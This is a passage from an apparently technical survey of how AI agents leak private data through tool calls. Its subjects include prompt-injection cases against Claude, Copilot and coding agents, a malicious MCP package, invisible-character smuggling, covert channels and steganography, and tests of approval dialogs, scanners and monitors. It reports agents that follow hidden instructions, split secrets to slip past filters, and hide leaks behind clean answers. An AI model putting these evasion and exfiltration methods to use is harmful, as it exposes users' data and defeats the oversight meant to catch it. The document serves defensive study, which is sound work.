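The flaw was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same leak with a folder of property documents. The user gave Claude a file from the internet that contained hidden instructions, and Claude uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The estimate included financial figures and partial social security numbers. This test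 used a Claude Haiku model, but Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting injections, leaked customer records in another scenario.

*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reported in March that an ordinary Claude.ai chat with no connected tools was exposed too. A link could open a new chat with a question already typed in, including text the user couldn't see. Once the user pressed Enter, Claude would search past conversations for sensitive material and upload it through the same file service. A redirect flaw on `claude.com` would also have let an attacker place the link in a Google advertisement that displayed Anthropic's address.

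Rehberger suggested from the start that the sandbox restrict Claude to the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic later did this in Cowork. According to InfoQ (2026), a proxy in the sandbox now accepts only the current session's token, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's overview of its sandboxes, published in late May, lists this leak among the risks the company had missed. The status of Claude.ai is less clear. Anthropic fixed the invisible-text problem, but Luz's report, last updated on 27 May, says the remaining issues are still being addressed.

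InfoQ draws the lesson that approving a domain gives the agent access to every function available there. Willison records three other products with an approved domain that an attacker could use:

| Product | Approved domain | How an attacker could receive data there |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A domain whose registration had expired | Register the domain |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | `webhook.site` | Create an address that records incoming requests |
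| Superhuman, January 2026 | `docs.google.com` | Create a Google Form, which can store data from a web address |

Salesforce and Superhuman fixed their products. A check on the user's account, like the one in Cowork, would help little with `webhook.site`, which exists to record requests from elsewhere. A vendor can remove that site from its list of approved destinations. Removing Google Docs would inconvenience users more, because many keep their own work there.

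### A package that copied every email

An approved tool can also leak data without anyone deceiving the model. Postmark sends email for other software. A developer with no connection to the company copied the code of its official MCP server and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public directory of software packages. According to the security company Koi, the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

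ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package stole email data from version 1.0.16 onwards.

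The model wrote the correct recipient and text in the arguments, and the package's code then added the attacker's address as a blind copy. Training the model to resist injection cannot prevent this kind of theft, and an approval dialog that shows the arguments would not show the added address. Someone could find it by reading the code or by checking the email logs for blind copies.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of those copies were in use. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed, which makes Koi's estimate look high. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove copies already installed.

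Koi describes the package as the first malicious MCP server found in the real world. It was available to the public and needed no prompt injection, whereas the other leaks in this section are researchers' demonstrations.

### How many servers could be part of a chain

When data leaks through non-malicious tools, different tools in a chain can supply the three parts of the lethal trifecta. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted how many public MCP tools could supply each part in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools, used a language model and human reviewers to select 5,666 candidates based on the tools' descriptions, and then tested the candidates in practice.

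| What the tool can do | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The 27.2% includes servers that have no defect. A server that reads files or sends email is doing what its users want, and it contributes to a leak only if the agent also has the other abilities. The survey may have missed some usable tools, because about 30% of the servers required accounts or access tokens that were hard to obtain.

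Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from tools on the list and tried each one ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution turned on. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent its contents through Gmail, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked had to put work plans into the name of a music collection. The researchers think its tools were too unrelated for the model to combine naturally.

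Requiring approval for each call could have stopped some of these leaks, but many people turn approval off. Zhao and colleagues, citing Anthropic, report that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let an agent run everything automatically.

Leak rates varied widely between models. With the web page, file and Gmail chain, DeepSeek R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75, across several applications and three styles of instruction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 trials each.

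Yet in Log-To-Leak, GPT-5 made the unauthorised logging call every time on the three servers it could use. The two experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show why the results differ. One plausible explanation is that a web page's request to email a private file looks like an attack, while a logging step in a tool's description looks like normal procedure.

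## Hidden encodings and very small leaks

Most of the leaks described so far put private text, plain or encoded, where an attacker could collect it. ZombieAgent and the attack on Claude's memory instead leaked information through which links the agent opened. Computer scientists have studied such leaks since the 1970s. They measure the leaks in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

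Four techniques are easy to confuse:

| Technique | What someone who inspects the data sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Scrambled text that is unreadable without a key | A WhatsApp message in transit |
| Encoding | The data in another form, which anyone who recognises the form can reverse | The personal details that ShadowLeak put in a web address |
| Steganography | Ordinary-looking data with no sign of a message | Invisible characters in a link |
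| Covert channel | Ordinary actions, with the information in a choice, an order or a time | ZombieAgent's page visits |

A filter can flag encrypted or encoded text as unusual even if it cannot decipher the contents. With steganography the text looks normal, and with a covert channel there may be no suspicious text at all.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its work without passing the data to the program's owner. If the program does the work badly, the customer can use the wrong output as evidence in a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no such evidence.

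Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and other storage that the program can write to and its owner can read. Legitimate channels carry information the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service. Covert channels were never meant to carry information, but the owner can learn something from them, for instance by observing how heavily the program loads the computer. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes timing channels as covert channels that convey information through when something happens, not what happens.

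A tool-call argument is most like the bill in Lampson's analysis. The recipient needs the bill, so the customer cannot simply block it, but the program that fills it in can choose its contents to convey other information. Lampson estimated that a bill in a suitably restricted form could still leak "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating the leak would take much stronger measures.

One such measure is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, and it would leave an agent without tools. Another is to let the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and have the system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. For an agent, ordinary code would have to supply every argument and decide when to make each call, which would leave the model little to do. Lampson's less demanding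 alternative, which is also available for tool arguments, is to accept some leakage from covert channels and limit how much they can carry.

### How much a choice can carry

If a model can choose freely among N values, one choice carries at most

capacity = log₂ N bits

No encoding can exceed this limit, and the choice reaches it only if all the values are equally likely. The choice carries less information if the attacker could have guessed some of them.

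| What the model chooses | Number of values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no argument | 2 | 1 bit |
| The weather tool's `units` argument | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of ZombieAgent's prepared addresses | 37 | 5.2 bits |

Radware used 37 addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space, so a six-letter name took six requests. The full name in its example has eight letters and a space, so it would take nine requests, which could carry at most 47 bits.

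A free-text parameter can carry the same name and much more in a single call. Base64, a common encoding, carries up to six bits per character, so a 1,000-character argument could carry 6,000 bits. ZombieAgent would need more than 1,150 requests to send that much.

The size of a leak in bits doesn't measure its harm. A single yes-or-no argument could disclose whether someone has a particular illness, although some information-flow control systems make exceptions for values this small. An attacker can also observe more than the argument. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or withholding a message.

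### How well these channels work with real agents

The formula gives a maximum, and real channels usually carry less because they are noisy. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in web requests. They offered agents four references, only one of which matched what the agent needed, and tried to infer which one from the requests that reached their own server. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

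| Where the information was | Trials with a usable signal | Correct inferences from those signals |
|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent requested | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether it made a request | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| How many requests it made | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order of the requests | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much data it fetched | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| When it made the request | 87.3% | 58.6% |

The page an agent opens depends directly on what it is looking for. The other signals are less reliable because caching can remove repeated requests, agents may fetch several pages at once, and network delays obscure the timing.

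Liang and colleagues then applied the method to whole tasks, using four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, and three models. They scored the attacker's guesses with F1, which is 1 only if the attacker recovers every item and adds no wrong ones. With about six probes per question, the average F1 was 0.89 for the concepts in users' questions and 0.80 for facts about the users. A few small choices can therefore reveal what a private question is about, though not its exact wording.

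The attacker has to put a link or pop-up on a page the agent visits, and sees only the requests to the attacker's own site. But the agent never copies private text into a request, so a content filter has no private text to detect. Liang and colleagues tested four existing defences, and none reduced the F1 score by more than 0.03.

Their own defence fetches a set of pages without regard to the private context and lets the agent choose among the local copies. It reduced both scores to 0.39 and needed no extra language model calls. However, the agent has to download pages it may not use, and the attacker still learns something.

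### When a hidden message is undetectable

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gives a mathematical definition of a well-hidden message. Let P_C be the probability distribution of ordinary data, and P_S the distribution of data that carries a hidden message. A method of hiding messages is secure to within ε if

D(P_C || P_S) ≤ ε

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

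D(P_C || P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum covers every possible piece of data x. D is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it grows as they diverge.

Cachin treats detection as a hypothesis test in which a detector must decide which distribution some data came from. It can make two errors, flagging ordinary data or missing a hidden message. If ε is 0, the detector must flag both kinds of data equally often, so one that flags 5% of ordinary messages catches only 5% of the hidden ones. If ε is slightly above 0, a detector that never flags ordinary data must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the hidden messages, which is about 93% for ε = 0.1.

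This limit applies to any detector that examines only the data, regardless of its computing power. But the attacker's protection weakens with repeated use, because the values of D add up when messages are hidden in several independent pieces of data. A defender may also have other evidence, such as the fact that a calculator doesn't need a paragraph of text as input.

Free text is hard to police partly because nobody knows P_C. A developer can list the legitimate values of the `units` argument and count how often each occurs, but a search query has too many acceptable wordings to list, and they vary with the user, the task and the model.

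*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the written reasoning of language models. To collect innocent examples, a researcher would first have to know which examples contain hidden messages, and that is what the detector is supposed to find out. Normal reasoning also differs between models, so examples from one may not suit another.

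Anwar and colleagues instead propose comparing how much a message helps a reader who can decode it with how much it helps an equally capable reader who can't. A large gap is evidence of hidden content. The method is promising for monitoring a model's own reasoning, since the developer can observe how the model performs. It is less useful against data theft, because the attacker is the reader who can decode the message, and the defender usually can't see what the attacker does afterward.

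### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters and digits. They were originally meant to mark the language of a text and now help form some flag emojis, such as those of England, Scotland and Wales, according to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. Software unaware of tags "will display any sequence of tag characters as invisible", according to a passage from the standard quoted in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*. Many language models can read these characters, and some can write them.

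An attacker can use invisible characters to hide instructions in an agent's input or data in its output. Microsoft 365 Copilot was vulnerable to the second use in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack in which a malicious email made Copilot search the victim's other messages and hide what it found in an innocent-looking link. The victim had to click the link for the data to leak. The demonstrations exposed sales figures and login codes.

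Rehberger reported the invisible-character problem on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report as low severity the next day. He submitted the full attack in February, and by July it no longer worked. Copilot appeared to have stopped displaying such links, but Microsoft did not reply when he asked what it had changed.

Invisible instructions made the coding agent Amp find a secret key and put it in a web address, where anyone who inspected the request could have seen it. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* says that Amp's maker, Sourcegraph, fixed this quickly after a report in June 2025, apparently by removing the invisible characters from the input. Rehberger had told all the major model vendors about invisible instructions, most at least 16 months earlier, but only OpenAI seemed to filter them out before they reached the model.

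BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII smuggling prompt injection vulnerability* reports that the security company FireTail told Google about the ASCII smuggling vulnerability in Gemini on 18 September 2025, and that Google classified it as social engineering and declined to fix it. Social engineering normally means deceiving a person, but in this attack the user sees harmless text while the model reads something else.

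The problem reappeared in skills, which are instruction files that users install to teach an agent a task. For Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger added invisible instructions to a copy of an OpenAI security skill, and Claude Code followed them. When he tried again on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused to follow the instructions. The Claude.ai website had no such protection when he checked. He also scanned two public collections of skills and found invisible characters, mostly in emojis, but no hidden instructions.

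*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) analysed 8,308 outputs from five models and found that they followed instructions hidden in invisible text far more often when they could use tools. The largest effect, a Cohen's h of 1.37, is equivalent to an increase in compliance from 0% to about 40%. Telling a model how to decode the text raised compliance by up to 95 percentage points, so some models that could follow the instructions rarely did so without that help.

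### What agents have done and what only laboratories have shown

In laboratory tests, language models can hide short messages in ordinary-looking text and recover them when researchers tell them to. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that this ability varies greatly between models.

The published leaks from AI products carried data in plain text, a standard encoding or invisible characters, or through a choice among links. These methods are simpler than hiding messages in fluent prose. The real theft through `postmark-mcp` involved no hidden message. Evidence that models can hide messages in fluent prose doesn't show that agents do this in tool arguments.

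Attackers have had little need for hidden encodings. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) measured leaks of unhidden data through tool arguments. Leakage was high when an adversarial prompt directed the model to use this channel, and the comparison with weaker prompts indicates that ordinary tasks did not cause it. Hiding the data better gives an attacker little advantage as long as plain text gets through, though this could change if filters improve.

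### Reducing what a call can carry

Developers can limit a channel's capacity without detecting any particular message. Each method makes the agent less useful in some way:

| Measure | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of values | Limits an argument to log₂ N bits | The tool rejects anything its developer did not list |
| Length limit | Limits the characters in each argument | Long legitimate inputs don't fit |
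| Normalised text | Removes invisible characters and unusual spacing | Some emojis and formatting change |
| Rewriting | Replaces the model's choice of words | Delay, expense and possible changes in meaning |
| Rate limit | Limits the number of calls | Long tasks take more time or stop early |
| Fixed release times | Prevents the timing from carrying information | Every message may have to wait |

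A fixed list of allowed values works best where the tool has few legitimate inputs. The weather tool's `location` argument could be limited to a list of 10,000 town names, but it would then reject every other place and could still carry 13.3 bits. If code supplies the value instead, as OpenAI recommends for values the developer already knows, the model can't put data in that argument.

Length limits are easy to add, and Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* recommends them for both input and output. But passwords, diagnoses and salaries are often short enough to fit within them. An agent can also spread longer data across many calls, so a length limit needs to be combined with a rate limit. For n calls with N possible values each, the arguments carry at most n × log₂ N bits. With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, a limit of five requests would have allowed 26 bits, or five characters.

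Removing invisible characters has little effect on most users, though AWS notes that some regional flags then appear as plain black flags. Invisible characters also control text direction in some languages, so a filter that removes all of them could damage legitimate writing. In Java, removing some characters can join the two halves of another invisible character, so AWS repeats the removal until the text stops changing.

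Metere tested a program that combines several of these measures and checks everything an agent sends. For each channel, Metere hid random bits in a message, passed the message through the program, and measured how much the recovered bits still revealed about the originals. By default, the program removed invisible characters, replaced lookalike letters and put structured data in a standard order, which reduced the capacity of those channels to zero.

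Messages hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or base64 still got through in full under the default settings, although the program logged every one. Stricter settings reduced leakage through these channels to zero too, but they can damage code, tables and attached data, so they are off by default. Metere wrote both the program and the attacks used to test it, so the zeros apply only to those attacks.

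The program can also have a language model rephrase each message, which should remove patterns that a list of rules would miss. Metere did not include this option in the measurements. Rephrasing adds delay and expense, and text that contains an injection could mislead the model that does it. It also preserves meaning, so a home address written in plain words would remain in the message.

Timing was harder to control. Rounding sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel's capacity, while releasing messages at fixed intervals reduced it to zero. Metere leaves fixed intervals off by default because users of an interactive agent would notice the delay.

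## How detectable the leaks are

Someone could notice a leak when the user approves a call, when a scanner examines the tool, when a monitor checks the arguments, or when the request crosses the network. In published tests, checks that rely on recognising malicious text have often failed. Rules limiting where a request may go have worked better, at least against attackers who did not try to get around them.

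### What approval dialogs show

The user knows what the task should involve, but can judge a tool call only if the confirmation dialog shows all of it. When Invariant Labs tested its poisoned addition tool in Cursor, the dialog showed a simplified summary of the call, and even the expanded view hid the stolen SSH key. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* reports that Windsurf, another coding agent, ran MCP tools by default without asking the user.

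Some software still runs tool calls without user confirmation. In November 2026, *When Neither Side Confirms* described a test server with a tool that deletes a note. Under their default settings, the coding agent opencode and four libraries for building agents, including OpenAI's, deleted the note without showing a confirmation prompt. Another version of the tool required a confirmation flag in the call, and the model set the flag itself. Codex and another coding agent, Crush, showed a confirmation dialog in interactive use, and cancelling it stopped the call.

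*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compared seven applications in November 2025 using four poisoned tools, one of which was a close copy of Invariant Labs' addition tool.

| Application | Visibility of arguments | Warnings about risks | Log of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | High | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Desktop | Partial | Yes | Partial |
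| Continue | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Partial | Unknown |
| Claude Code | Partial | Partial | Unknown |
| Langflow | Low | Partial | No |
| Cursor | Low | No | No |

"Low" means that the application hid or shortened the arguments, or made the user scroll a long way to see them. All four attacks succeeded in Cursor, including the credential theft that Invariant Labs had demonstrated seven months earlier. The paper concludes that the choice of application matters more than the model. But Cursor's result may partly reflect its models, because it ran several on its default setting, while most of the other applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, which itself refused some of the attacks.

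The security company Adversa AI found that Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server could also leave the end of a long command off the screen, so a user could approve the command without seeing the harmful part. The company first saw this in version 3.4.20, and the problem was still there in version 3.9.8. Adversa AI suggests wrapping the text so that the whole command is visible, or at least showing the command's length.

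Even an approval dialog with enough room may not display every character. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested servers built with three different libraries and found that, with each one, invisible characters in a tool's description reached the model but did not appear in the approval view. The paper recommends showing a visible placeholder for them, like the empty box that web browsers show when a font lacks a character.

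### Whether users read the dialogs

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone is not evidence that users are careless.

In a more informative test, which used dangerous commands, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. After many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

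Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disagreeing with the approach. The testers were looking at commands that were themselves dangerous, and a few extra sentences in a tool-call argument may be harder to notice.

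Whether a user can spot a leak also depends on who writes the text in the dialog. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and leaves it out of an otherwise accurate description of the email. The user can't see the extra recipient if the dialog uses the agent's description, but can see both recipients if code outside the agent builds the dialog from the actual call.

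Fifteen current language models, acting as approvers, reviewed both versions. All of them approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the actual call. Across a wider set of attacks, the share they caught rose from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

No people took part, so the experiment shows how much an accurate dialog helps an attentive approver, not a tired one. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated human approvers, and an agent that kept sending requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even with the accurate dialog. They checked seven systems for running agents and found no limits on such repeated requests.

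### Scanners of tool descriptions

A scanner can examine a tool before anyone installs it. Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 malicious tool descriptions written by ContextLeak and 200 descriptions of ordinary tools. They repeated the test for each of the three kinds of context that ContextLeak targets.

| Detector | Ordinary tools flagged | Malicious tools missed |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 1–2% | 99–100% |
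| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 97–100% |
| MCPScan | 1% | 100% |

The low false-alarm rates don't show that the scanners work, because a scanner that never flags anything has no false alarms. The first three programs look for prompt injection in general. MCPScan was the most promising because its developers built it for MCP. It analyses a tool's code and uses a language model to label each description as malicious, suspect or safe. The code analysis could not help because the code in the test was harmless, and the language model flagged none of the malicious descriptions.

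ContextLeak's descriptions present the user's context as information the tool needs to work correctly, as many honest tools' descriptions do. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner did better on their attack scenarios, probably because more of those contained the kind of text it searches for. Jia and colleagues used the detectors as released. A detector trained on descriptions like ContextLeak's might do better, but attackers could then write their descriptions differently.

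Developers can also train the model itself to ignore injected instructions. Jia and colleagues tested three such models, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Model | Selected the malicious tool | Chose the right tool in ordinary tasks | Quality of arguments, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34–67% | 18% | 3.55 |
| StruQ | 6–9% | 15% | 2.83 |
| SecAlign | 6–10% | 17% | 2.57 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 33–68% | 17% | 3.30 |

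StruQ and SecAlign selected the malicious tool much less often, but GPT-4o rated their tool-call arguments lower on ordinary tasks. Meta-SecAlign lost less quality but gave almost no protection. Jia and colleagues conclude that StruQ and SecAlign resist the attack mainly because they have become worse at using tools.

The numbers support this only in part. SecAlign chose the right tool almost as often as the original model, but when the target was the user's prompt, the rate of choosing the malicious tool fell from 43% to 10%, so something other than general incompetence must have contributed. However, the original model chose the right tool so rarely that the test gives little evidence of how much the same training would impair a capable agent.

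When the two models did call the malicious tool, StruQ's arguments matched the user's prompt with an edit-distance score of 0.75, while SecAlign's scored only 0.13. The original model's score was 0.69.

### Scanners of tool code

Other scanners ignore the description and follow data through the tool's code. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 10,655 MCP servers written in five programming languages. Its scanner marks the sources of sensitive data, such as a password in the code or a file of credentials, then follows the data through assignments, function calls and stored objects. It reports a leak if the data can reach a sink, a place where the data becomes visible to others. Sinks include log entries, outgoing web requests and the results a tool returns to the model.

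Flagging values by variable name alone would cause many false alarms. A variable called `tokens_used`, for example, usually counts word fragments and holds no secret. The scanner therefore checks the surrounding code before it treats a value as sensitive.

The scanner flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and confirmed 192, so about 96% of the flags were correct by their definition. They also report no false negatives, but they checked only flagged servers, which can't show what the scanner missed, so the share of leaks it finds is unknown.

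Most of the problems were careless logging:

| What the scanner found | Servers |
|---|---|
| Credentials written to a log or the screen | 1,110 |
| Personal details written to a log or the screen | 628 |
| Secrets written directly into the code | 293 |
| Sensitive data in an outgoing request or a tool's result | 43 |
| Contents of a sensitive file in an outgoing request or a tool's result | 10 |

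A server can appear in more than one row. Even the small number of outward flows may overstate the danger, because Yan and colleagues count servers that include an API key in a request to a search service, which is the normal way to use such a service. The 12.4% is good evidence that many developers handle secrets carelessly, but it doesn't measure how many servers steal data.

Code scanning is also poorly suited to detecting leaks through arguments. The code of Invariant Labs' addition tool, for example, is harmless. The scanner also relies partly on names such as `password` or `api_key` to identify sensitive data, so it would probably miss a private conversation sent in a field called `query`. A remote server's operator may not publish its code, or may run code that differs from the published version.

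### Monitors that read the arguments

A monitor that reads each call after the model has written it can catch a leak whatever caused it. Companies already use data loss prevention (DLP) software to search outgoing email and files for sensitive content. Microsoft says its Purview DLP can also inspect tool-call parameters and block sensitive data, but gives no detection rates. DLP products that monitor only the network may miss these calls. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that such products often do not inspect JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses.

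Deciding which private data belongs in a call is the harder problem. Jia and colleagues note that tools often need context to work, so a strict filter would block legitimate use. For example, a filter that only looks for medical terms would treat "asthma" the same way in a search for a clinic and in a call to a calculator.

Comparing the call with the user's request should help detect leaks, and the 98% catch rate in Kodathala and colleagues' experiment is encouraging. But the approvers in that experiment had an accurate account of the call and a clear statement of the task. Real tasks are often vaguer, and an agent may have good reasons to do something the user did not mention.

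The best-known product of this kind is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. According to Hyrax, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that human testers had mostly let through. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that at the launch in March, the classifier missed 17% of risky actions and blocked 0.4% of safe ones. The classifier cannot see the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot persuade it that a bad action is justified.

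An outside test was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 software operations scenarios. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which bypassed the classifier. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so the 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use, but it shows how much a monitor's accuracy depends on the test. All of these figures cover risky actions in general, and the rate for private data in tool-call arguments could be quite different, especially if the call looks like routine work.

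In August 2026, Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent that follows instructions it believes come from a credible source. He said the best models are good at getting through firewalls in such cases, and he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Silent Egress: clean answers and leaking requests

Network traffic shows what the agent did even when its answer doesn't. Lan, Kaul and colleagues measured this difference in *Silent Egress* (February 2026). In their experiment, the user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The software automatically fetches the page and adds its text to the context. Instructions from the attacker tell the agent to send a secret from the context to the researchers' server, then answer as usual.

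The researchers put the instructions in the page's title, metadata, main text or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. It never did so in another 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer contained no sign of the leak, so a person or monitor reading only the answers would have missed all but about 21 of the 423.

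#### Splitting the secret

A filter that inspects requests one at a time may not recognise a piece of a secret. To measure this, Lan and colleagues define

Leak@k = runs with sensitive data in at least one of the first k requests ÷ all runs

Leak@1 was 0.967 when the agent sent the whole secret and 0.263 when it sent pieces. Some of this drop occurred because the more complicated instructions failed more often. The agent contacted the attacker in 238 of 240 runs with the whole secret, but in only 185 of 240 with pieces. Splitting still made a large difference among the runs that made contact, where the share with sensitive data in the first request fell from 97% to 34%.

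The paper's figures for Leak@3, which covers the first three requests, cannot be right. Any run with sensitive data in the first request also has it in the first three, so Leak@3 can never be lower than Leak@1. Yet for split secrets, the paper reports a Leak@3 of 0.158, which is lower than its Leak@1.

The exact size of the Leak@1 result is also uncertain, though its direction is plausible. Lan and colleagues count even a fragment of the secret as sensitive data, so if most of the 185 runs sent a fragment in their first request, Leak@1 should have been close to 0.77. The reported 0.263 may instead measure how often the software recognised the data, which would still be relevant to a company that relies on similar software.

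#### Which defences worked

Lan and colleagues then ran each defence 30 times on one combination, with the instructions in the page's main text and the secret sent whole.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to leak | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels that mark outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and labels together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
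| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the agent still tried to leak the secret every time, but code outside the model blocked every attempt. The model itself became no more resistant. The warning and labels depended on the model to follow them, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded with both in place.

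The results for the last two filters are puzzling, because these filters inspect a request after the model has written it and so should not change how often the model attempts a leak. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such monitoring is active, but nothing in the set-up they describe would reveal the filter to the model. The two zeros are therefore weak evidence that content inspection works. The attack was easy for the suspicious-address filter to catch, because its requests used the word "collect", one of the words that filter blocked in addresses.

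#### What carries over to real agents

The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. The secret was already in the context, the system prompt had no security advice unless the researchers added it, and the only model tested was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because the injected text was simple. That may be true for this model and set-up, but 88% is a poor estimate for the best-protected models of 2026, which resist simple injections far more often.

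The test of the allowlist favoured the defender, because the attacker's domain was not on the list and the attack made no attempt to use a permitted site. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could use a compromised website or a redirect from a trusted one. The attacks on Copilot and Claude used permitted services in this way. An allowlist stops the simplest leaks, but its effect against a determined attacker depends on what the permitted sites allow.

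The finding about clean answers is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it only requires a model to complete the user's task after making the extra request, which strong models can also do. The ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent attacks produced the same behavior in ChatGPT.

### Why most alarms would be false

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Let p be the share of calls that leak data, d the share of leaks that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless calls that it flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

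P(leak | alarm) = d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and one of those calls leaks data. A monitor that detects 95% of leaks and flags 1% of harmless calls would raise an average of 0.95 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. Staff who investigate each alarm would soon face the same fatigue as users who approve each call.

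Catching more leaks hardly increases the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every leak, only one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make one alarm in 106 real. With the figures reported for Claude Code's classifier in March, which missed 17% of risky actions and blocked 0.4% of safe ones, about one alarm in 480 would be real. The leak rate in this example is invented, because nobody has published one for agents in ordinary use. A company under active attack would have a higher leak rate, so more of its alarms would be real.

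Combining two signals can help much more than improving one. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the first, the two monitors' errors are independent, and staff investigate only the calls that both flag. About one in 12 of those calls would be a real leak, and the pair would still catch 90% of leaks. In practice, though, signals are rarely independent. For example, a legitimate update to a tool may change its description and add a parameter, triggering two false alarms at once.

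False alarms also limit attempts to catch well-hidden messages, as Cachin's analysis of steganography implies.

### Signals worth combining

Microsoft recommends looking for changes in an agent's behaviour as well as sensitive content. Three of its signals are particularly relevant to leaks through arguments:

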